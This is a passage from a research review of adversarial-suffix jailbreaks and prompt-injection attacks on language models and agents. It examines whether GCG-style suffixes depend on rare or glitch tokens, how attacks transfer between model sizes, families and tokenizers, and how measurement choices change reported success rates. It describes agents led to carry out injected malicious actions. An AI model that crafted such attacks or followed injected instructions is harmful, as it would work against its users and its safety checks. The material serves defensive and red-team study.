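| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 24% | 82% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% | 8% | 95% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 7% | 97% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 30% | 94% | 91% |
| Vicuna-13B | 70% | 60% | 98% | 95% |
| Average of ten models | 28% | 24% | 89% | 82% |

The attacks keep most of their success without the rarest pairs, so they used these pairs when they could but rarely needed them. But they may still need unusual text. On Llama-2-7B, the median score of the restricted PRS suffixes was 36,045, just under the limit, which makes them stranger than almost all ordinary writing. On the same model and the same 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no limit and 62% with this one, but struggled to get above 25% with a stricter limit that would reject 5% of ordinary text. Part of that drop may be unrelated to rarity, since any restriction leaves the search fewer suffixes to choose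 from. The PRS template also contributes to the attack's success, whatever the suffix contains.

The attacks also used different kinds of pairs. Against Llama-2-7B, unrestricted PRS relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the corpus. Restricted GCG overused pairs typical of Reddit and underused pairs typical of program code, relative to their share of the corpus. On most of the other models, both attacks used pairs typical of code. Against Vicuna-13B, PRS used the same few pairs for nearly every request, presumably because that model is so easy to attack that those few were enough.

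Against Llama-3.1-8B, even the unrestricted suffixes consisted of more common token pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained this model to resist gibberish. Another possible explanation is that the researchers scored every suffix with Llama 2's vocabulary, which is a quarter the size of Llama 3.1's. A long Llama 3.1 token would often split into several shorter ones, and token pairs within a word are usually common.

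The transfer tests used GCG and PRS prompts built on Llama-2-7B under progressively stricter limits on rare token pairs, and tried them on six larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. As the limits tightened, success on Llama-2-7B itself fell, but transfer stayed high on most targets. Transfer should have fallen too if the models shared a weakness to rare pairs in particular. It was lowest to Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-405B. Hermes 3, which another developer fine-tuned from the same base model without particular attention to safety, was more vulnerable. Both models share the same original training, so the difference probably comes from what their developers did afterwards. All the targets are from 2024 or earlier.

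### Glitch tokens in optimised attacks

Some older evidence supports the version of the hypothesis about individual tokens. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran GCG with many different aims, mostly against Llama-2-7B-chat, and counted which tokens turned up in the results. Frequent tokens included brackets and other punctuation, a fragment of the marker that separates user and assistant turns, and several glitch tokens, including "Mediabestanden", "oreferrer" and "Webachiv". The researchers found the glitch tokens through GCG's results, without searching the vocabulary for them, and to their knowledge nobody had reported any in a Llama tokenizer before.

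It's hard to say how much the glitch tokens contributed. A token can appear often in a search's output without helping the attack succeed, and these counts don't separate attacks that worked from attacks that failed. Geiping and colleagues saw no evidence that any of the strategies they observed was necessary.

They also ran searches over parts of the vocabulary. In one task, the suffix had to make the model reveal its hidden instructions, and they scored each attack by how much of those instructions it recovered.

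| Tokens allowed | Number of tokens | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII (basic Latin characters) | 25,420 | 69% and 73% (two attacks) |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82% |
| No letters at all | 1,582 | 80% |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 63% |

The attack without letters is the most informative because it did better than the two ASCII attacks even though it can't contain any of the glitch tokens named above. But in another task, where a customer-service bot had to promise a refund, it scored under 10%, while the ASCII attacks mostly scored 100%. That gap may reflect the difficulty of spelling out a refund in punctuation more than the rarity of the tokens.

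*GlitchPatch* provides more recent and more direct evidence. Using a procedure from earlier work, the researchers inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. When the GlitchPatch method replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same strings, the rate fell to 6.1%. The text was the same in both cases, so the choice of tokens must have made a difference. But the paper uses the broad definition of glitch tokens, so not all of them are rare. The result shows that such tokens can weaken refusals, but it doesn't show whether GCG suffixes work that way, because no one searched for these tokens as part of an attack.

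### Pairs of incomplete characters

Tokenizing the same text in two ways is a good method for separating the effect of the tokens from that of the text. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* to study tokens that contain part of a character. For example, one token may end with the first two bytes of a three-byte character and the next may begin with the third, so only the pair forms valid text. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 1,224 such incomplete tokens, which can form about 71,000 valid pairs.

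Jang and colleagues chose token pairs whose text mixes two writing systems, assuming that a model would almost never have seen them, and called them improbable bigrams. To rule out under-training as a cause, they ranked each model's vocabulary using Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only tokens from the better-trained half. They tested up to 100 pairs per model with four prompts that require repeating the phrase, and counted a failure only if the model failed on all four. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with similar ranks. They also re-tokenized the original phrases so that no token crossed a character boundary.

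| Model | Improbable bigrams | Pairs of complete tokens | Same phrases, split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

(The figures are the share of phrases that the model failed to repeat.)

Well-trained tokens can thus cause failures in an unfamiliar pair, as the hypothesis would predict. But the two comparisons show that an unfamiliar sequence is apparently not enough to cause failures. The pairs of complete tokens were probably just as unfamiliar, since they were paired only by rank, and most of the models had little trouble with them. The new splits are unfamiliar too, because the tokenizer never produces them, yet failures fell sharply in four of the five models. Jang and colleagues suggest that an incomplete token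 has little meaning of its own and that the model relies on familiar neighbours to interpret it.

The researchers couldn't explain why Command R was an exception. Most of its test phrases combined Hebrew and Korean, but that doesn't seem to be the reason, because the new split reduced failures from 32 to 20 on 38 such phrases in Llama 3.1.

Improbable bigrams depend on how a vocabulary splits characters. Jang and colleagues point out that someone could use them to identify the model behind an anonymous service. For the same reason, they should transfer much more readily to models with the same tokenizer than to models with a different one. However, the experiment measured only whether a model could repeat a phrase, and failing to do so doesn't show that the model would answer a harmful request.

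### Attacks that need no odd tokens

Many attacks work without unusual characters. When Hofer and colleagues restricted GCG to printable ASCII, it still succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, and fluent attacks written by another language model reached 45.2%. The ASCII result is limited evidence that attacks don't depend on rare tokens, because "Mediabestanden" and the other glitch tokens named above are also plain ASCII.

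Fluent attacks can succeed, so rare tokens aren't necessary in general, though gibberish suffixes could still work by a different mechanism. Fluent attacks don't always do better than gibberish ones. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, three attacks designed to be readable had average success rates between 10% and 22%, far below that of PRS. Two of them used Mixtral, an older open model, to write or revise the text, while Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5. The ranking of attacks may depend more on the quality of the model that writes them than on the rarity of their tokens.

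An attack can work with a single, very common token. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that adding one space at the end of the conversation template reliably made open models answer harmful requests. Many of the other tokens that worked were also very common in training data. The proposed explanation, nearly the opposite of the rare-token hypothesis, is that the token appeared often in training, in contexts that lead the model away from refusing.

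Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, provide indirect evidence that successful suffixes consist largely of common tokens. They split their suffixes with six tokenizers and compared the results in pairs. On average, 81% to 84% of the tokens from one tokenizer also appeared in the other's version, although only 49% of the entries in one vocabulary exist in another. Tokens shared across developers' vocabularies tend to be common. The text as a whole was still unusual, and a filter strict enough to reject 5% of real user prompts reduced success on Llama-2-7B from about 90% to 38%.

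Strange text can still be meaningful to a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search that rewrote the background passages of question-answering tasks into strings that look like noise to people. Across a range of models, including commercial ones, accuracy with the rewritten passages was 82.0% of the original on one set of questions and 61.6% on another. The models couldn't have answered so many questions correctly if they could extract nothing from unfamiliar sequences. Different models seem to extract similar content from the same odd string, which fits the shared-representation explanation better than a shared lack of experience with such strings.

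### What would test the hypothesis

None of these studies compares token frequency in successful and failed suffixes, although suitable collections exist. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used 1,200 GCG suffixes built on Gemma-2-2B, tried each on 741 harmful instructions, and graded the answers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* used 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. If the first part of the hypothesis is right, the stronger suffixes in these collections should contain rarer tokens or token pairs than the weaker ones from the same search.

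Simply counting the rare tokens in a suffix could mislead, because some tokens in a suffix do nothing. *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes a way to remove them without a significant loss of success, in one case cutting a suffix from 30 tokens to 18. Removing these tokens before comparing frequencies would avoid counting rare tokens that may only be left over from the search. Using a model with public training data, such as OLMo, would also help, because frequencies could then be counted in the data the model was trained on.

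An experiment would be more convincing than a correlation. One could run the same search three times, with the 5,000 most common tokens, 5,000 rare ones, and 5,000 chosen at random. The random set would control for the smaller choice of tokens, which makes any search harder. A fourth run could allow only common tokens and forbid rare pairs, to separate the effect of rare tokens from that of rare pairs. Trying all the resulting suffixes on other models would then test whether attacks transfer because the models had little training on the same tokens or pairs. If so, suffixes made of common tokens in common pairs should lose much more of their success on the other models than on the source.

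## How well do attacks transfer between model sizes and families?

Evidence that attacks can transfer between model sizes goes back at least to GPT-2. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a gradient-guided search, a forerunner of GCG, to find triggers, which are short strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever the rest of the input is. They built a six-token trigger to make the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 write racist text, and tried it on the 345-million-parameter version. The smaller model's output was explicitly racist in 63% of samples and the larger model's in 58%. The two models have the same tokenizer and training data, and neither had safety training for the trigger to overcome.

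Wallace and colleagues also attacked systems that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. The trigger contained a false answer, and the attack succeeded if the system chose exactly that answer. For "who" questions, a trigger worked 48% of the time on the source, the system it was built on, and 22%, 15% and 4% on three other systems. Two of those three read words character by character, so they divided the text differently from the source. When the researchers built the trigger on two copies of the source with different starting values, success fell to 34% on the source but rose on the other three systems. Deleting words from a trigger always weakened it on the source, but for "why" questions it raised success on one of the other systems from 50% to 73%.

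Such a search therefore partly overfits to the source model. Zou and colleagues saw the same thing with chat models. Over a 500-step GCG search, transfer to other models improved during the first half and then declined, although the suffix was still getting slightly better on the source models. In *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), carrying several candidate suffixes through the search instead of one improved transfer to seven target models.

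### The first results on commercial models

Suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. Success rates on commercial models varied much more. The table gives the rates over 388 harmful requests.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
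| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of four prompts works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Adding Guanaco, another chat model derived from Llama, to the source models seems to have helped greatly against Claude Instant 1 and hurt slightly against GPT-4, but each of these rows comes from one or two suffixes, so the difference could be due to chance. Joining three suffixes more than doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 compared with the Vicuna suffixes. It lowered the rate on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and replied with a request for clarification.

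The last row has the highest success rates because a request counts as a success if any of the four prompts worked on it. For the same reason, it is the least informative about any one suffix. Even by this generous count, almost no requests succeeded against Claude 2.

### When suffixes fail to transfer

These results led many people to believe that a suffix built on one model would work on nearly any other. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. For each source they ran GCG three times on 25 harmful requests, and had a classifier called Llama-Guard decide which answers were harmful. They then reported

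change in success = success rate with the suffix − success rate without it,

counting negative values as zero.

One study began with the same source models as Zou and colleagues. Two of the three combinations of source models produced suffixes with some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes built on Vicuna alone also worked on Guanaco-7B. On Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average change was zero, even though the suffixes were tested on the same requests used to find them. Vicuna uses the Llama 2 vocabulary and MPT uses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary, so here the suffixes worked on a model with a different tokenizer and failed on one with the same tokenizer.

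Meade and colleagues also found that suffixes didn't transfer reliably between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat in either direction. This is the clearest published failure of transfer between two sizes of one model, but the suffixes built on the 13B model barely worked even on that model. They raised its attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three produced no harmful answers after up to 24 hours of search. The prompts that Boreiko and colleagues built on Llama-2-7B, partly with a stronger search than GCG, often transferred to larger models. Meade and colleagues' result may therefore reflect a weak search as much as a real difference between the two sizes.

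Their better-supported finding is that suffixes transferred far more readily to models that had no preference optimisation for safety. Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, and the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models had gone through it. The other models had learned to refuse, if at all, by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. One of these, OpenChat-3.5-7B, still resisted some suffixes.

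Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on Saferpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with 2,000 safety examples added. The resulting model has the same tokenizer, original training and chat template as Llama2-7B-Chat, and it answered only about 2% of plain harmful requests. But suffixes from other models often transferred to it, while almost none transferred to Llama2-7B-Chat, even from the most favourable source. Meta probably used much more safety data as well as a different method, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Still, two models can refuse plain requests about equally well and differ greatly in how they respond to a transferred suffix.

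*Snare* (2026) describes an even closer pair of models, an original and a copy defended by a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained to mislead searches for adversarial suffixes. Suffixes built on either model almost never worked on the other, so sharing a tokenizer, an architecture and the original weights was not enough for transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning may well reduce transfer less, however, because it is not designed to interfere with suffix searches.

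### From Qwen3-4B to larger models and other families

The most detailed recent measurement comes from Hofer and colleagues, whose test agents handle e-mail, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat. Their attack is a prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an e-mail. The instruction is in plain language, with 15 tokens chosen by GCG before it and 15 after it. A "single-task" injection targets one combination of user request and malicious instruction. A "universal" injection uses one set of surrounding tokens optimized to work across 18 such combinations.

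The injections were built on Qwen3-4B and tried, unchanged, on seven other models. Every model had the same test cases and number of runs, and a program checked whether the agent had carried out the malicious action.

| Model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
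| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the universal injections kept 76% of their success on the 32B model and 62% on the 235B model, while the single-task ones kept about 40% on both. This fits the earlier signs of overfitting, because searching for an injection that works in 18 situations at once leaves less room to exploit the peculiarities of one. Most of the single-task loss occurs between 4 and 32 billion parameters, with almost no further loss from 32 to 235 billion.

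Hofer and colleagues kept only the 20 test cases, out of 80, in which an injection had already worked on Qwen3-4B, the source model. Over all 80 cases, the success rates on Qwen3-4B were just 23.0% and 24.1%. Selecting cases this way is sensible in a transfer study, but it inflates the source model's success rate relative to the others, so the true drop in success on the larger Qwen models may be smaller than it looks.

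The rates also include cases in which a model would have followed the plain instruction without the extra tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time in the workplace chat tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, and almost never in the other two domains. If the larger Qwen models follow the plain instruction about as often, some of their 22% to 36% success rates are not due to transfer of the optimised tokens.

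Finally, a larger model may be harder to attack in general. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models even when the search ran directly on them. A lower success rate on Qwen3-235B could come from this robustness.

The same problem affects the comparison between families. All four models from outside the Qwen family are closed commercial models, and at least GPT-5 is hard to attack by any method. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write fluent attacks using TAP, a method that revises each injection according to how the target responds. These attacks worked about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B but below 5% of the time on GPT-5, even though TAP was working on GPT-5 directly. An injection from Qwen3-4B would probably do no better. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training are the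 main barrier to transfer, more than size. Separating the effect of family from the effect of robustness would require a target from another family that is about as easy to attack as Qwen.

The fluent attacks suggest one reason for the gap. Injections that posed as an urgent order from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored these and carried on with the user's task, or asked a clarifying question. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like normal document content, such as payment details on a bill the user had asked the agent to handle. A search on Qwen3-4B may never find this kind of attack, because it can stop at a cruder one that works. Hofer and colleagues ran their transfer test only with GCG injections, so it doesn't show how well the fluent ones would transfer. All the commercial models they tested date from 2025, and their developers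 have since replaced them.

### Attacks built on more robust models

If easy targets lead to crude attacks, attacks built on robust models should transfer better. Attacks written by people follow this pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks from vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. According to Hofer and colleagues, the competition also produced 95 successful attacks on Qwen that failed on every closed model.

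The participants wrote these attacks themselves, without searching over a vocabulary, but the attacks transferred in much the same pattern as GCG attacks. An attack on Qwen can therefore fail on a closed model for reasons other than mismatched tokenizers. Dziemian and colleagues found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability, so the more robust models were not necessarily the larger ones.

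Automated suffixes show a similar asymmetry in at least one case. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of two models, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen suffixes did to Llama. But building suffixes on a more robust model can only help if the search succeeds on that model. When Meade and colleagues used their preference-optimised models as sources, many of the searches failed, and the resulting suffixes didn't transfer consistently to any other model.

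### From large models to very small ones

Attackers usually want to transfer attacks from a small open model to a large closed one, while defenders may be interested in the reverse. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks on three models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and tried them on six models with 125 million to 1 billion. They used GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm) and PAIR (a predecessor of TAP). They define the transfer rate as the share of cases in which both the large and the small model gave an unsafe answer.

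For GCG, the rate reached 0.88 and was highest on OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, neither of which has the same vocabulary as any of the three source models. The GCG prompts affected the newer SmolLM2-135M much less than SmolLM-135M, which is the same size and from the same developer. For AutoDAN, the highest rate was 0.53 and most were below 0.2.

The 0.88 is not evidence that GCG suffixes transfer well from large to small models. Very small models have had little or no effective safety training, and many would probably produce something unsafe in reply to the harmful request alone. Cai and colleagues compare their jailbreaks with harmless prompts, which can't rule this out. They also found that the rate for GCG stayed about the same throughout the search. If the suffix were causing most of the unsafe replies, the rate should have risen as the suffix improved.

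The distinction hardly matters for Cai and colleagues, who want to detect harmful prompts whatever the cause. Their safeguard has a tiny model draft 20 answers to each prompt, and blocks the prompt if a classifier finds more than 15% of the drafts unsafe. Using drafts from OPT-125M reduced missed attacks by 57% for GCG and 8% for AutoDAN, compared with running the same classifier on the prompt alone, and 98% of harmless prompts still got through. An attacker could look for prompts that affect the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that such prompts are difficult to find with a gradient search when the two models have different vocabularies. This is less of an obstacle for methods that need no gradients, such as the one Nurlanov and colleagues developed.

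### How the measurement changes the figures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on success rates that aren't comparable. Transfer studies are especially prone to this problem because each success rate depends on how the researchers treated both the source model and the target model.

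The choice of judge can completely change a result, especially when the judge only checks for stock refusal phrases. In one of Meade and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to steal from a shop, and the suffix leads a Starling model to explain how to *prevent* theft. A phrase check would probably count this as a jailbreak. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that such checks gave much higher success rates than GPT-4o did as a judge, for every model tested. They were almost useless for gpt-oss-20b, which rarely uses the stock phrases in its reasoning. But language models also make poor judges in some settings. When Hofer and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with what the agents had done, only 52% of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29% of those on GPT-5.

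The number of attempts matters most when success is rare. If an attack works with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 8% over four attempts and 38% over 24. A transfer rate "under 2%" is therefore less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Universal TAP succeeded in 4.7% of runs on GPT-5, but over four attempts it succeeded at least once in 30% of the test cases. Repetition also raises Zou and colleagues' figures for PaLM 2, since they sampled eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. They used a single answer for the GPT and Claude models, so the columns of their table aren't strictly comparable.

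Choosing the best suffix has a similar effect. Meade and colleagues repeated part of Zou and colleagues' experiment, using the original phrase check, and reported both the best and the average result from three suffixes. In these results, each suffix attacks the model it was built on.

| Model and requests | Zou and colleagues | Repeat, best of three | Repeat, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, requests used in the search | 100% | 96% | 89% |
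| Vicuna-7B, new requests | 98% | 93% | 76% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests used in the search | 88% | 85% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, new requests | 84% | 60% | 38% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffix that did best on the search requests beat the average suffix by 35 percentage points. Choosing the best suffix is legitimate for an attacker who can test suffixes before using them. It is misleading in a comparison between models, because a target tested with the best of three suffixes will look more vulnerable than one tested with a single suffix.

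The transfer rate also depends on which requests are counted. Suppose a suffix works on the source model for 40 of 100 requests and on the target for 20, all of them among those 40. The transfer rate is 20% over all requests and 50% over those where the suffix worked on the source. Meade and colleagues used all requests, whereas Hofer and colleagues kept only cases with some success on the source. Cai and colleagues' formula gives 20%, but they also describe their rate as the share of successful attacks that transfer, which would be 50%.

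Many of the tests are also small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. If a suffix fails on all 25 requests, as many did in Meade and colleagues' tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, since (1 − 0.11)^25 is about 5%. Hofer and colleagues ran each model 480 times per type of injection, but those runs cover only 20 test cases, and the universal figures come from at most four different injections. The gap between 36% on Qwen3-32B and under 2% on GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 36% and 30% on the two larger Qwen models could easily be due to chance.

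## How much of the transfer does a shared tokenizer explain?

A suffix normally reaches its target as text, which the target then tokenizes again. A target that shares the source model's tokenizer is therefore the most likely to receive exactly the tokens that the search chose. This could plausibly help the attack transfer, but nobody seems to have measured the effect with everything else held equal. The closest existing data, from attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, show almost no advantage, though they are too few to rule out a moderate one.

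### From token IDs to text and back

A search can settle on tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text, as in the low-es-t example earlier. Attack programs therefore convert each candidate x to text and back, and keep it only if

encode(decode(x)) = x.

Candidates often fail this check. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, rejected 56.4% of candidates in an analysis of 3,000 GCG runs because no text could produce those token sequences. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG skips the check when every candidate at a step fails it, so a suffix that no text can produce can still get through.

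Earlier programs checked the suffix on its own, although the model's tokenizer receives the whole conversation. The end of the request can merge with the start of the suffix, and the end of the suffix can merge with the chat template. *AdversariaLLM* therefore encodes the whole conversation at once. On average, this rejects slightly more candidates than nanoGCG, an existing implementation, which rejected 54.7%. But the difference affected 94% of runs, and in some of them up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were unreachable. Together with other fixes, such as correcting misplaced spaces and end-of-turn tokens, the stricter check raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, so software faults may explain some published failures.

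*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) avoided this loss by re-tokenizing every candidate before scoring it, so only suffixes that worked as text scored well. The paper reports no noticeable effect on the success rate.

All these checks use the source's tokenizer. If a suffix passes, a target with the same tokenizer will split it into the same tokens, except perhaps at its edges, where a different chat template could cause different merges. A target with another tokenizer may split it differently.

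### Searching on several models at once

A second reason gradient searches usually use a single tokenizer is that GCG can add the gradients of two models only if their vocabularies match entry by entry. Meade and colleagues could combine the two Llama 2 chat models with each other, but not with Gemma or Starling. The source models that Zou and colleagues combined all descend from Llama. A gradient search over several models therefore usually tests a suffix under only one way of splitting the text.

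A method that needs no gradients can avoid this restriction. RAILS, the method that Nurlanov and colleagues developed, makes random token swaps and writes each candidate out as text. Every source model then splits the text with its own tokenizer, and the program computes

total loss = Σ wⱼ · (loss of model j on its own tokens).

The loss is low if the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement. A large fixed penalty applies from the point where the model's most likely answer departs from that phrase. The weights wⱼ shift during the search towards models that the suffix has not yet broken. Any models can serve as sources if the attacker can see their next-token probabilities.

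### Two cells out of four

To separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of training, a study would need pairs of models in all four cells of this table.

| | Same or very similar training | Different training |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokenizer | Two sizes of Qwen3 | Apertus and Mistral-Nemo; Pythia and MPT-7B |
| Different tokenizers | Qwen3.8-27B and its byte-level version; the TokSuite models | Qwen3 and GPT-5 |

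Comparisons between model families cover only pairs of models that share both a tokenizer and similar training, and pairs that share neither. Suppose attacks transfer 40% of the time within a family and 5% of the time between families (the numbers are invented). If the tokenizer caused the whole gap, attacks would transfer 40% of the time between models that share only a tokenizer and 5% of the time between models that share only similar training. If training caused it, those two rates would be swapped. It's also possible that matching tokens help only when the two models have learned to respond to them in the same way, in which case both rates would be 5%. The family comparison fits all three explanations equally well.

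The targets in the four cells would also have to be about equally hard to attack. Otherwise a heavily defended target, like the one in *Snare*, would make it look as if a shared tokenizer doesn't help attacks transfer.

The bottom left cell is the hardest to fill, because developers rarely train the same model twice with different tokenizers. The byte-level model in *One Byte, One Token* comes close. The paper kept all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B and removed only the merged tokens from its vocabulary. Immediately after this change, the two models differ only in the tokenizer and the deleted embeddings. However, the byte-level model reads text poorly, partly because the original had hardly ever received text as single bytes. In Chinese text, 99.4% of characters never reached it that way. An attack might therefore fail on the byte-level model because the model can't read the suffix. Further training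 improves its reading but makes the comparison less clean. The paper used training data that the model had generated itself, which probably keeps the two versions fairly similar. It would be useful to try the same suffixes on both, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### Does DeepSeek-R1 share Qwen's tokenizer?

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* makes the most direct claim that tokenizers matter. The researchers used GCG to build ten-token suffixes on two small reasoning models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. They added the suffixes to school maths problems and measured how much longer four larger models' answers became. The first column below is calculated from their figures, and the last is the difference between the two source models.

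| Target | Tokens without attack | Llama suffixes | Qwen suffixes | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 456 | +297 | +647 | 350 |
| o3-mini | 385 | +245 | +596 | 351 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,269 | −87 | +260 | 347 |
| QwQ-32B | 2,149 | −157 | +657 | 814 |

Only the Qwen suffixes lengthened the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. The researchers attribute this to tokenizer compatibility, saying that both models use Qwen's tokenizer.

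For R1 this appears to be a mistake. According to its model card, DeepSeek trained R1 from its own DeepSeek-V3-Base. It used Qwen2.5 and Llama models only as starting points for R1's smaller distilled versions, which it trained on R1's answers. The full R1 appears to have its own vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, similar to the 129,280 entries that Tang and colleagues list for DeepSeek-VL2. Qwen2.5 models have 151,643 regular tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The mix-up is understandable because the two small source models in the experiment were distilled versions with "DeepSeek-R1" in their names.

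If R1 does have its own vocabulary, its result is an example of transfer without a shared tokenizer. The OpenAI models are a second example, since both sets of suffixes worked on them even though they use neither Qwen's tokenizer nor Llama's. They also showed by far the largest relative effect. The Qwen suffixes made o3-mini's answers about 150% longer, compared with 21% for R1 and 31% for QwQ.

The last column of the table is evidence against the tokenizer explanation even if R1 uses Qwen's vocabulary. Qwen suffixes did better than Llama suffixes on every target, and their lead on R1 was almost the same as on the two OpenAI models. If a shared tokenizer helped, the lead should have been larger on R1. The Qwen suffixes seem to have been stronger in general. Their lead was larger on QwQ, which uses Qwen's tokenizer, but QwQ also comes from Qwen's developer and normally writes much longer answers.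 As a share of normal answer length, the lead was 38% on QwQ and 77% on o1-mini.

The experiment also used only 50 problems, and the transfer results include neither a measure of spread nor a test of random suffixes on the larger models. On the two small models, ten random tokens shortened answers to these problems by 4% and 13%. The Llama suffixes shortened R1's and QwQ's answers by about 7%, so they may have had no more effect than random text would.

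### Nearly identical tokens, similar success

Nurlanov and colleagues' transfer tests are more informative because two of their source models, Qwen and Llama 3, split text almost exactly as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do. Both extend the vocabulary of those GPT models, and most English text will still split as before if a developer adds new merges after the old ones.

Nurlanov and colleagues report that Qwen's vocabulary contains 99% of the GPT-3.5/4 entries and Llama 3's contains 100%, after rounding, while Llama 2's contains only 14%. The 1% missing from Qwen's vocabulary may be multi-digit numbers. Qwen splits every number into single digits, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), so it doesn't need entries for the 1,100 possible strings of two or three digits, which would make up about 1.1% of the GPT vocabulary.

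The researchers also split their suffixes with each tokenizer and compared the results. For suffixes built on a single model, 99% to 100% of the tokens matched between Qwen, Llama 3 and the GPT models. Only 86% of the tokens in Llama 2's version also appeared in the GPT version, so about three tokens in a suffix of 20 differed.

An attack from Qwen or Llama 3 on a GPT model is therefore close to the top right cell of the table above, because the two models have nearly the same tokens but different training. An attack from Llama 2 or Vicuna, which uses Llama 2's tokenizer, belongs in the bottom right cell. The next table gives the success rates for suffixes built on one model.

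| Source | GPT vocabulary contained in the source's | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14% | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 99% | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |

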